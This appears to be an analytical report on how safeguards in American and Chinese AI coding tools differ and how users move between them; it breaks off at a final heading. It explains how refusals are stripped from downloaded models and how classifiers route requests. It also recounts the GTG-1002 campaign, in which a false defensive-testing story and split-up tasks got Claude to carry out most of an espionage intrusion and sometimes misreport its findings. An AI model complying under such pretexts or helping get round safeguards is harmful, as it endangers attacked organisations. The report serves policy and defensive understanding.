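# Uneven Safeguards in AI Coding Tools Across Countries, and Jurisdictional Arbitrage

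## The safeguards in AI coding tools, and how users move between countries' tools

An AI coding tool is software that writes, runs and changes computer code on a user's instructions. Claude Code, from the US company Anthropic, and Codex, from its competitor OpenAI, are two of the best known. ZCode, from the Beijing company Z.ai, is a Chinese counterpart. These tools can run commands and connect to other machines, so they are useful for both defending networks and breaking into them. Developers restrict them with written rules, trained refusals, filters and account checks, and governments add laws. These restrictions vary by developer and country. If one tool refuses a request, a tool from elsewhere may accept it, and in 2026 both attackers and defenders moved between American and Chinese tools. It is harder to establish whether they moved because of weaker rules or for a more ordinary reason,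 such as a lower price.

### Model, program and host

A coding tool has three parts: a model, a harness and a host. The model is the AI system that takes in text and produces text, including code and commands. The harness is a program that shows the model the user's files, carries out the commands the model proposes and returns the results, repeating this until the task is done. The host is whoever operates the computers that run the model. Unless the user changes the setup, Anthropic supplies all three for Claude Code, and the harness sends every prompt, along with the code it has read, to Anthropic's cloud, as the chip maker AMD explains in a guide to running Claude Code on one's own hardware.

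A coding tool and the model it runs on can come from different countries. For example, a user can change a setting in Claude Code so that its requests go to Z.ai's servers and a Chinese model answers them. Z.ai tests its own models this way. *GLM-5.3*, the model card for the company's August 2026 release, reports coding and hacking scores that come largely from runs inside Claude Code.

Commercial products also combine parts from different countries. Cursor, a US coding program, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Users noticed traces of Kimi in it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor confirmed this, and that an executive estimated the Chinese base accounted for about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model. In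 a public reply reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), Moonshot added that Cursor accessed Kimi through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised partnership. A developer using Composer 2 was therefore using an American program and a partly Chinese model on a third company's computers, so the question of which country's safeguards apply has to be answered separately for each part.

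Cursor could build on Kimi because Moonshot publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reserves "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download and modify, and distinguishes these from fully open-source models, which also require the release of training data and code. Users can run a downloaded model on their own or rented computers, which is called self-hosting, and the developer cannot see how they use it. Developers can instead keep the weights and sell access through an API, a paid connection to a model on the developer's machines. The strongest US models are available only through an API, while leading Chinese developers mostly publish their weights. OpenAI, a US company, also publishes the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month, according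 to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

### Six layers of protection

Up to six layers of protection can stand between a user's request and a harmful result. Downloading the model removes some of them. In resale, a third party passes other people's requests through its own account. This mostly leaves the layers running but hides the user they were meant to apply to.

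| Layer | Who operates it | After a download | After a resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Developer or host | Only the licence remains | Bind the reseller; the buyer may never see them |
| Model-level safeguards | Developer, during training | Remain until someone removes them | Remain |
| System-level safeguards | Host | Gone, unless the new host adds its own | Remain, if requests still reach the original host |
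| Abuse monitoring | Host | Gone | Covers the reseller's account, not the buyer |
| Identity checks | Host | Gone | Cover the reseller, not the buyer |
| Law | States | Still binds the user, but investigators have fewer records | Still binds everyone; records lead first to the reseller |

Terms of use cannot prevent misuse by themselves, but they give a host grounds to act. Under its Usage Policy, Anthropic may warn a user, slow or limit the account, or close it. When a user downloads a model's weights, only the licence terms remain, and the developer has little means of enforcing them. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although their licence prohibited it. Some licences do not prohibit harmful uses at all. The Italian company noze read Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 and describes it in *GLM-5.3* as a near copy of the MIT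 licence, a short and very permissive standard text. The one added condition requires firms that sell access to models and have revenue above $10 billion a year to pass a security review by Z.ai. On that reading, using GLM-5.3 for illegal hacking would not breach the licence.

Model-level safeguards are refusals that developers train into a model's weights, so they go wherever the weights go. But whoever holds the weights can retrain them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges that refusals are much easier to remove from open models than from closed ones. The report adds that many users lack the skill or motive to do this, but one skilled person can do it for everyone else. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have modified specifically to disable their safeguards. They also hold that enough retraining will undo any model's safeguards,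 so developers can at most make removal laborious. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data would be a more durable approach, and in experiments it has substantially reduced what models know about biological weapons risks. Whether it can work for hacking remains an open question, because the knowledge attackers need is closely tied to the knowledge defenders need.

System-level safeguards run alongside the model on the host's computers. Anthropic, for instance, uses classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. A developer can publish such filters with the model's weights, but users who run the model themselves can leave the filters off.

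Abuse monitoring works more slowly, by examining accounts and traffic over time. Anthropic made 30-day traffic retention mandatory for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Monitoring is one of several powers that come from hosting a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the others as limiting the rate of use, detecting anomalies, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and withdrawing the model, and notes that a developer has none of them over a downloaded copy. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version, but it cannot do this for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b.

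Identity checks mostly relax the other safeguards for people who can show a legitimate need. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved security professionals access to models with fewer blocks, in three tiers. Individuals such as independent researchers and bug hunters can apply for the lowest tier, which covers incident response and validating vulnerabilities. Authorised penetration testing requires a higher tier. Models that are publicly available to download have no such check.

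Law has the widest reach of these safeguards. Computer-crime law applies to the person who breaks in, whatever tool they used, while AI law applies mainly to developers and hosts and is often written as if they still control the model. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) criticizes the European Union's AI Act and the draft code of practice that accompanied it on this point. The Act covers any model made available in the EU, including one that a foreign developer posts on a public download site, but duties to monitor a model after release achieve nothing once users run it themselves. De Gregorio adds that self-hosting makes attacks harder to trace because no provider has a record of the activity.

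### One request, three routes

Suppose someone asks a coding tool to check whether a server has a published vulnerability. The tool would connect to the server, identify its software and version, and compare them with public lists of vulnerabilities. An administrator would ask for this before installing a patch, and an attacker would ask for it before breaking in. The request is dual-use because both people would word it the same way and differ only in their authority over the server.

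A request sent through Claude Code and Anthropic's own service is subject to all six layers. The user has an account and has accepted the Usage Policy. A classifier then screens the prompt. In its description of the filters on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects many of these requests to pass, but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.

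A request blocked on Fable 5 goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If that model's safeguards also block it, Anthropic advises the user to reword the message or, if the purpose is defensive, to apply for verification. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, by Helton, describes a security worker who received an error from Claude Code with a link to the application form and was approved for dual-use work a few days later. How often the safeguards affect honest users depends on which users are counted. Forrester relays Anthropic's figure that Fable 5 falls back to the older model in under 5% of sessions, but most sessions have nothing to do with security. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief found that routine defensive terms often triggered the switch, including "CVE", the label for an entry in the public catalogue of flaws. If the user then asks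 for a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get in, the request counts as high-risk dual use, which Anthropic intends to block on Fable 5.

Z.ai's own service can have the same layers of safeguards: an account, terms, filters on the company's servers, and monitoring, with Chinese law behind them. How strict the filters are is much less clear. The most detailed outside test of a Z.ai model is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, and it cautions that results on Z.ai's service may differ. The test therefore covered only the refusals trained into the model, which refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks that had no malicious framing. A politely worded request to check a server would very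 probably get past that training, but it is unknown whether a filter at Z.ai would then catch it.

Z.ai treats its service and its weights differently. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model had become so good at exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners had access, but 杨's *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that every subscriber to Z.ai's coding plan got the model that same day. If DoNews is right, Z.ai delayed only the release of the weights, which it could not undo. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people used or changed the model once the weights were public.

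When a user self-hosts GLM-5.3, only the model's trained refusals and criminal law restrict the server check. The user needs no account with Z.ai, no classifier screens the prompt, and nobody reviews the traffic afterwards. If the model refuses, the user can modify it or look for a copy that someone else has modified. The main obstacle is hardware. The model has 753 billion parameters, so even at one byte each it needs about 750 gigabytes of fast memory, which in practice means a rack of expensive chips or a rented equivalent. A company that rents out the chips has terms and payment records, though it would not ordinarily read the prompts. Smaller versions need less memory. GLM-5.3-Flash has under half as many parameters, and by noze's count people had downloaded it almost five times as often as the full model by early September.

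A commercial host can also serve the downloaded model to paying customers, as Fireworks did for Cursor. The host's terms, filters and monitoring then apply, under the law of the country where it operates, so use of a Chinese model on an American host can be supervised under American law.

### Forum shopping, arbitrage and four questions

In law, forum shopping means looking for the court most likely to rule in the claimant's favour. With AI tools, it means trying one tool or provider after another until one complies. Jurisdictional arbitrage is the narrower practice of choosing a tool, host or location because the rules or their enforcement are weaker there. Someone who gives up on one American model and gets the answer from another is forum shopping, but this isn't jurisdictional arbitrage because both models are American. Someone who picks a Chinese model because it is cheap is doing neither.

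CAISI tested the US models as the public gets them, with filters, and GLM-5.2 as a self-hosting user would get it, with no filters added. The comparison shows what each user would encounter, but because only the US models were tested with filters, it doesn't isolate differences in how the developers trained their models.

The difference in safeguards could come from national rules, or from open weights and company choice. If gpt-oss-120b loses the same layers of safeguards on download as GLM-5.3 does, then the loss comes from the download rather than the developer's nationality. The two causes are hard to separate in China, where publishing weights is partly government policy. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping urging an audience in Shanghai in July 2026 to "encourage open-source", in a speech in which he also warned about AI. Tech Policy Press'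 *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that the risk of cyber misuse has evidently not yet been enough for Beijing to prevent open releases. But Beijing doesn't require companies to release models openly just because it allows them to, and the two-week delay of GLM-5.3 looks like a company's decision. Özcan and colleagues found that firms in general differ in this way, and that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

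Switching to another country's coding tool is technically easy because the programs are interchangeable. Hardware costs can make switching harder, and so can developers' limits on which countries they serve, though resellers help people evade those limits.

Users may switch to another country's tool for its price or capability rather than because its safeguards differ. Price is a serious alternative explanation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the running cost of GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of the leading US models. Capability is a weaker explanation, at least for the hardest work. Two security firms cited by Axios found GLM-5.2 level with US models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, but CAISI placed its overall hacking ability about four months behind the best public American model. The British government's AI Security Institute,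 as Lawfare reports, put an earlier group of Chinese models four to seven months behind. An attacker who accepts that lag must gain something else, which could be lower cost, privacy or the absence of refusals. The best evidence of motive is a record of a refusal followed by a switch. Hugging Face, which runs the main public site for sharing models, has described making such a switch as a defender, turning to GLM-5.2 after US models declined to help it investigate a break-in.

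## US coding tools: usage rules, classifiers, account monitoring and the law

American developers wrote most of the restrictions on their coding tools themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both use refusals, filters, identity checks and account monitoring on their hosted models, and in 2026 both relaxed some of these controls for security workers they had vetted. The federal government asks for early access to the strongest models but does not require it, and state law covers only extreme incidents. As a result, safeguards vary between companies and sometimes between customers of the same company.

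### The written rules

Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whether security work is allowed depends mainly on permission. Users may not look for flaws, exploit them or bypass security controls "without authorization of the system owner". The same section covers malware, tools for knocking services offline and programs that break into many systems at once. It exempts research, testing and tool-building if the user owns the system, the owner has agreed to the work, or the system falls within a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. The current text took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. The policy applies to Claude Code users and to people who reach Claude through a cloud company. It also forbids jailbreaking without Anthropic's permission and returning under a new account after a ban.

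OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, are much shorter. They forbid users to damage or break into other people's systems, including through "malicious or abusive cyber activity". They contain no general exemption for authorised testing, though a test the owner has agreed to is hardly "abusive", and OpenAI can approve exceptions for particular partners. They also ban "unsolicited safety testing" and attempts to get around the company's safeguards.

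Google and xAI have written more general rules. The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars content that facilitates phishing, malware or the disruption of other people's services. xAI's January 2025 acceptable use policy mostly tells users to obey the law, avoid harming people and respect its guardrails.

### Refusals, classifiers and the weaker model

Starting with GPT-5.2, OpenAI trained its models specifically to refuse hacking requests, and it extended that training in later models, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Coding tools run commands as well as answer questions, so the model also has to learn when not to run a command. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training in simulated work environments, some built from real users' security-related sessions.

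Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is the first model that OpenAI rates "Critical" for hacking. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced tasks such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that demonstrates that a flaw is usable. OpenAI also trained a second, stricter refusal setting into the model. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, this setting makes Astra refuse most of the dual-use requests that it would normally accept.

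Anthropic has published more detail about its classifiers, which sort requests into the four classes described earlier. On Fable 5, the prohibited class includes ransomware, other malware, hidden channels for controlling infected machines, and techniques for evading security software. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of these techniques. The high-risk dual-use class covers most penetration testing, in which a tester breaks into a system with the owner's consent to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's written policy allows this work, but the classifier blocks it because a prompt does not prove that the owner has consented.

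Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, but considers it beneficial to let Fable 5 find and fix those that many models could find. It applied the same reasoning when it reviewed a reported technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in the report. It concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to its strongest models.

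A draft scale for rating jailbreaks turns this reasoning into a procedure. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the first score is zero, the rating is zero. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious, but one that did so today would rate zero because every scanner already detects it. By the same logic, each improvement in freely downloadable Chinese models lowers the rating of what an American model might reveal and weakens the case for blocking it.

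Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* sets out how Claude Code hands a flagged hacking request from Fable 5, or its successor Fable 5.1, to the weaker Opus 4.8:

1. The classifier checks the user's message together with everything the model reads, including files and web pages. A malware sample in a project folder can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious.
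2. Claude Code reruns the request and labels the answer with the weaker model's name.
3. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If the suspicious text is still there, the classifier may block it again.

Users can turn off the switching, and a block then pauses the conversation. Customers who build on the API must set up the switching themselves. Anthropic applies a similar arrangement to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, from which flagged hacking requests can also be routed to Opus 4.8.

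The switch limits how capable the help is, and many harmless requests still get an answer. A good deal of legitimate work also triggers it, and Anthropic tells users to expect "high fallback rates" on security tasks. Its billing rules imply that its hacking filter is less accurate than its filters for biology, AI development and the copying of its models. When a classifier blocks a request in one of those three categories before any output appears, Anthropic still charges for it, explaining that false positives are lowest there. It does not charge for hacking requests blocked at the same stage.

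### Verified access

In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took different approaches to giving defenders stronger tools. Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave only a limited group of defenders and providers of critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic later said that it had wanted strong enough safeguards before offering that level of ability to everyone, and that it had them in place with Fable 5.

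OpenAI announced it would expand Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it started in February, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The most thoroughly vetted could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them. OpenAI argued that it should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and proposed objective identity checks, which it hoped to automate.

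The two approaches have since become more similar. OpenAI reorganised its access into two tiers in August (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026), and Anthropic introduced its present three tiers in October.

| Tier | Who can get it | What it opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real |
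| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | General-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Approved defenders | Models trained specifically for cybersecurity |

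The Daybreak descriptions come from OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). In the Codex app, a user approved by OpenAI can switch on reduced refusals for a single request. Google also restricts its most capable hacking configuration to a separate access tier, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

Anthropic's checks grow stricter with each tier. It asks individuals for government photo identification and may ask for a live selfie. Organisations seeking Red Team Access must confirm that they run background checks and control their testers' devices, and must supply evidence such as a professional accreditation or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at every tier. A verified firm needs separate approval to use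 the models on clients' behalf, and cannot yet offer a product that lets customers prompt the model themselves.

These programmes appear to work for the people they admit. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, Daybreak Blue raised completion of tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws to 100% for both Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That result doesn't cover people who are still waiting for access or were turned down. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which is a long wait for someone who has just discovered an intruder, and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though demand has made the second target slip.

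### Monitoring accounts

A classifier can miss an attack that a user splits into harmless-looking pieces. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes as a central threat that a user can combine permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful whole. To detect this, a company has to keep records and compare them over time. OpenAI gives its monitoring systems more context when an account looks high risk.

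Data retention is a condition of access to the most permissive models. Anthropic requires members of its verification programme to let it keep their data. It exempts the internal work of organisations that already have an exemption for its strongest models, and it is preparing an option for customers to keep the records in cloud storage they control. OpenAI warned in April that its permissive models may not be available to customers who want it to keep no data. It was most concerned about customers who connect through another company's platform, where it has less information about who is using the model and why.

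The best-documented case of monitoring is Anthropic's detection of an espionage campaign run through Claude Code in 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labels GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

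The operators built a framework that connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source hacking tools. Once someone entered a target, the framework divided the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and assigned them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for real cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was taking part in defensive testing. Together, the cover story and the divided tasks got around Claude's training to avoid harmful behaviour.

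Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases the figure on the volume and pace of activity, which peaked at thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, and writing and delivering an exploit, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People still chose the targets, authorised the move from scouting to exploitation and decided which data to take. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. The estimate does not measure how much less the group would have achieved without AI.

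Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and says it could do so because the activity was sustained, but it does not describe the specific signal. Over the next ten days its investigators mapped the campaign, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The company then improved its hacking classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Its monitoring stopped the campaign on its own platform, but only after the attackers had broken into several networks. Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's description of these events because the company holds the traffic data.

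In this case, a group working for the Chinese state used Claude, a closely monitored American product, when capable Chinese coding models were free to download. The group did not get weaker safeguards by choosing Claude, so the attraction was more plausibly Claude's greater ability. However, Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude and does not know what else it was running.

### What the threat reports add

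By 2026 many other groups were working in the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates in Hunan province, targeted about fifty organisations and ran an automated search for flaws in security products. One of their workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. In another, a Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security software and rebuild it until the software no longer recognised it.

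The attackers in these hacking cases used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its stronger models, Fable and Mythos, and points to their safeguards as a reason. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Fable 5 was generally available for less than three months of the period and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

Stolen credentials weaken both monitoring and identity checks, because the thief can pass as a verified customer in good standing until someone notices the theft. One French-speaking activist targeted European political parties and media for a month using only API keys (codes that give a program access to a paid account) stolen from Anthropic's customers. The activist's traffic was mixed with that of the legitimate owners. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used a key stolen from one victim to attack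 other organisations for about three weeks.

OpenAI publishes similar reports. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted since February 2024, for activities including hacking, scams and influence campaigns. The February 2026 edition notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. A ban by one company may therefore remove only one of an attacker's tools. Both companies choose which cases to publish, so the reports cannot show how common misuse is or which company catches more of it.

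### American models outside the developer's control

Once someone downloads OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b or Amazon's Ergo, whose weights were released on 1 December 2026, the developer can no longer monitor how that copy is used. The same is true of GLM-5.3. OpenAI also cannot move a suspicious user of downloaded gpt-oss-120b to a stricter refusal setting or send a request to a weaker model.

OpenAI therefore offers both a closely monitored hacking-capable model and a model it cannot monitor at all. An attacker can avoid supervision without leaving American products, but must accept a less capable model, because OpenAI keeps its strongest models on its own servers and those of its cloud partners.

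### Federal and state law

President Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" on 2 June 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls it a marked change from his largely hands-off approach to AI. Even so, the order only encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to their models. It is expressly not intended to create a mandatory licence or permit for developing or publishing a model.

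The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A developer may ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", and may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) instead places the 30 days before the broader release, but a developer can decline on either reading.

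An American company can therefore publish a model's weights without federal approval under this order. It could volunteer the model for review first, which would matter more than usual because nobody can recall the copies after release. The order does not require Chinese developers to take part. The government can still test a foreign open-weight model by downloading it, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then everyone else can download it too. For closed models, CAISI depends on developers' cooperation. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements to give its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major models before and after release.

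The order's firmest provision, which concerns users, directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing criminal law, including against people who break into computers or use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully, Latham & Watkins (2026) reports. This applies whichever country's model the person used, provided investigators can find them.

Pillsbury notes that California and New York have gone further than the federal government by passing laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Broadly, a cyberattack qualifies only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight and the resulting catastrophe kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or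 causes over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

The GTG-1002 campaign would probably not have met California's threshold, because human operators approved its main steps and Anthropic reported no deaths or damage on that scale. Anthropic appears to have notified victims and published an account voluntarily.

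No US law appears to impose a general duty on AI developers to monitor their users for hacking or to report those they catch. Federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but not cyberattacks. California's SB 53 creates a partial, indirect duty. If a large developer commits to monitoring in its published framework and then fails to do it, the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Federal politicians may weaken such state rules. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft, circulated around the time of the June order, that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. It also reports that the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

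## Chinese coding tools: usage rules, registration, monitoring and the law

The Chinese state has written many more rules for AI services than the US government has. A developer that offers an AI service to the public in mainland China must test its output, file the service with the authorities and report users it finds breaking the law. But these duties mostly don't apply to services offered abroad, and the tests mainly concern political and social content. A foreigner who pays for a Chinese API is bound mainly by the company's terms, and someone who downloads a Chinese model is bound by little more than a licence. Chinese companies publish far less than Anthropic and OpenAI do about how closely they watch for hacking, so their monitoring is hard to judge.

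### What the terms forbid

Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all forbid unlawful use of their services, which covers breaking into other people's systems. Their specific rules on hacking are less clear. Z.ai's *Terms of Use* (2026) prohibit unauthorised access to networks, data theft and the deliberate spread of malicious programs, but list them among activities that endanger Z.ai's own security, so the ban might not protect anyone else's systems. A separate clause clearly does cover outsiders, because it bars any use that threatens critical infrastructure or national security.

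Developers who use Z.ai's API accept a further ban on "any generation of malicious code", with no exemption for testers who have the system owner's permission. Taken literally, the ban would stop these testers from asking for a proof-of-concept exploit, which Anthropic's written policy allows. The model's own safeguards are much weaker than the contractual ban, and CAISI rated those of the downloaded GLM-5.2 as mixed.

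DeepSeek (2026) forbids users of its general service from producing instructions for a crime. It also forbids "attempting to probe, scan, or test vulnerabilities" without permission, again in a passage about the security of its own services. The exception for permission leaves more room for authorised testing than Z.ai's flat ban.

DeepSeek puts much of the responsibility for how its API is used on its customers. Its *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026) describes the API as a neutral, basic technology that cannot determine how people use it. Customers must supervise their own users, take measures against misuse and compensate DeepSeek for losses their users cause. This arrangement makes sense when the customer is a firm building a product for other people, but it fails when an attacker writes a program that calls the API directly, because the attacker is then the customer DeepSeek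 expects to watch for misuse.

Moonshot AI's *Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit making, sharing or using tools designed to compromise network security. They also ban jailbreaking in unusual detail, listing random characters, homophones and other disguises for forbidden requests. Chinese internet users have long used homophones to get political words past censors, and Moonshot probably wrote the clause with that habit in mind.

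Z.ai and Moonshot both forbid users to give technical, advertising or payment help to people who endanger network security. This rule comes almost word for word from China's Cybersecurity Law, even though both companies' English terms are contracts with firms in Singapore. DeepSeek contracts with its users from Hangzhou, under Chinese law. Alibaba Cloud offers its Qwen models through companies in Singapore, Malaysia and the US state of Delaware.

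Alibaba's *Model Governance* describes Qwen as intended for "lawful, constructive purposes" and broadly forbids using it to cause harm. Alibaba Cloud's *Product Service Agreement* also requires customers to follow a separate Acceptable Use Policy for the company's cloud services.

The rules written specifically for coding subscriptions mostly protect revenue. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Code Community Guidelines* highlight four prohibitions, none of which mentions hacking: reselling an account, repackaging the service as a product, disguising which program is sending requests, and training other models on the output. Z.ai's *Subscription Terms* for its coding plan forbid unlawful use but give much more detail on sharing and resale. Each subscription belongs to one person, who may use it only in coding tools that Z.ai recognises, such as Claude Code. Connecting a home-made attack program would therefore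 break the subscription rules, and the user would have to pay for the ordinary API instead.

### Licences for downloaded models

Once a user downloads a Chinese model's weights, only the licence still binds them, and these licences have generally become more permissive. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, came with a list of banned uses that included illegal activities and help with weapons of mass destruction, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Uses (Safety and Legal Restrictions)*. A month later DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which has no such list.

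Z.ai advertised the openness of GLM-5.2. In the model card, as quoted by SemiAnalysis, it promised an MIT licence with "no regional limits". Alibaba has released most of its open Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which, like the MIT licence, is a standard licence without rules on use. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 adds one condition to the MIT text, which requires very large commercial users to display the model's name.

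Some American models also have permissive licences. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0, so an attacker who downloads it faces roughly the same licence terms as one who downloads Qwen.

A commercial host can add conditions that a downloader would not face. Databricks, a US data company, offers Moonshot's Kimi models to its customers. It protects Moonshot's business by forbidding customers to remove Moonshot's notices or use the models to build competing AI systems.

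### Sign-up, monitoring and bans

Foreign users can access Chinese services with little proof of identity. DeepSeek accepts an email address or an account from another company. Z.ai and Moonshot let people use some features without registering, though both require an account for others. Moonshot AI's *Account and Verification* lists a higher rate of API calls among the benefits of the identity checks the company offers API customers. Anthropic, by comparison, blocks fewer hacking requests from security workers who prove their identity and purpose.

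All three companies give themselves the right to monitor users. DeepSeek may review users' behaviour "by technical means", which its terms describe as risk filters and databases of illegal content. Z.ai may examine registration details and usage, question a user and restrict the account if the answer is unsatisfactory. It also mentions "AI-driven filtering mechanisms", so its hosted service has some kind of filter around the model. But Z.ai mentions the filter in a passage about inaccurate or inappropriate output, and does not say that the filter looks for exploits or malware.

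Moonshot gives the most practical detail. Its risk detection for Kimi Code considers IP addresses, conversation behaviour and usage patterns. It tolerates VPNs, which hide a user's location, but treats sharing an account through a proxy as a violation. It suspends accounts and answers appeals from API customers within one to three business days, which suggests that suspensions do happen in practice. However, the guidelines mainly concern resale, and a system tuned to detect account sharing may miss a single user who attacks many companies.

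DeepSeek keeps records of suspected crimes and reports them to the authorities. Its January 2025 API terms also provided for this (DeepSeek, 2025). Moonshot reserves the right to report violations too.

None of the four companies appears to publish threat reports like those of Anthropic and OpenAI. They may still be catching hackers and reporting them only to the police, the channel that Chinese law prescribes. They also have a political reason for silence. Anthropic publicly attributed the GTG-1002 campaign to the Chinese state, and a company in Beijing or Hangzhou could hardly do the same if it found such a group among its own customers. Without published cases, outsiders cannot tell how many attackers each company catches, if any.

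*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that DeepSeek stores user data in China, where the law obliges companies to cooperate with intelligence agencies. A defender who pastes an unpatched flaw into DeepSeek's service therefore makes it accessible to the Chinese government. Self-hosting the model avoids this, so careful defenders as well as attackers have a reason to download the weights.

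### What Chinese law requires

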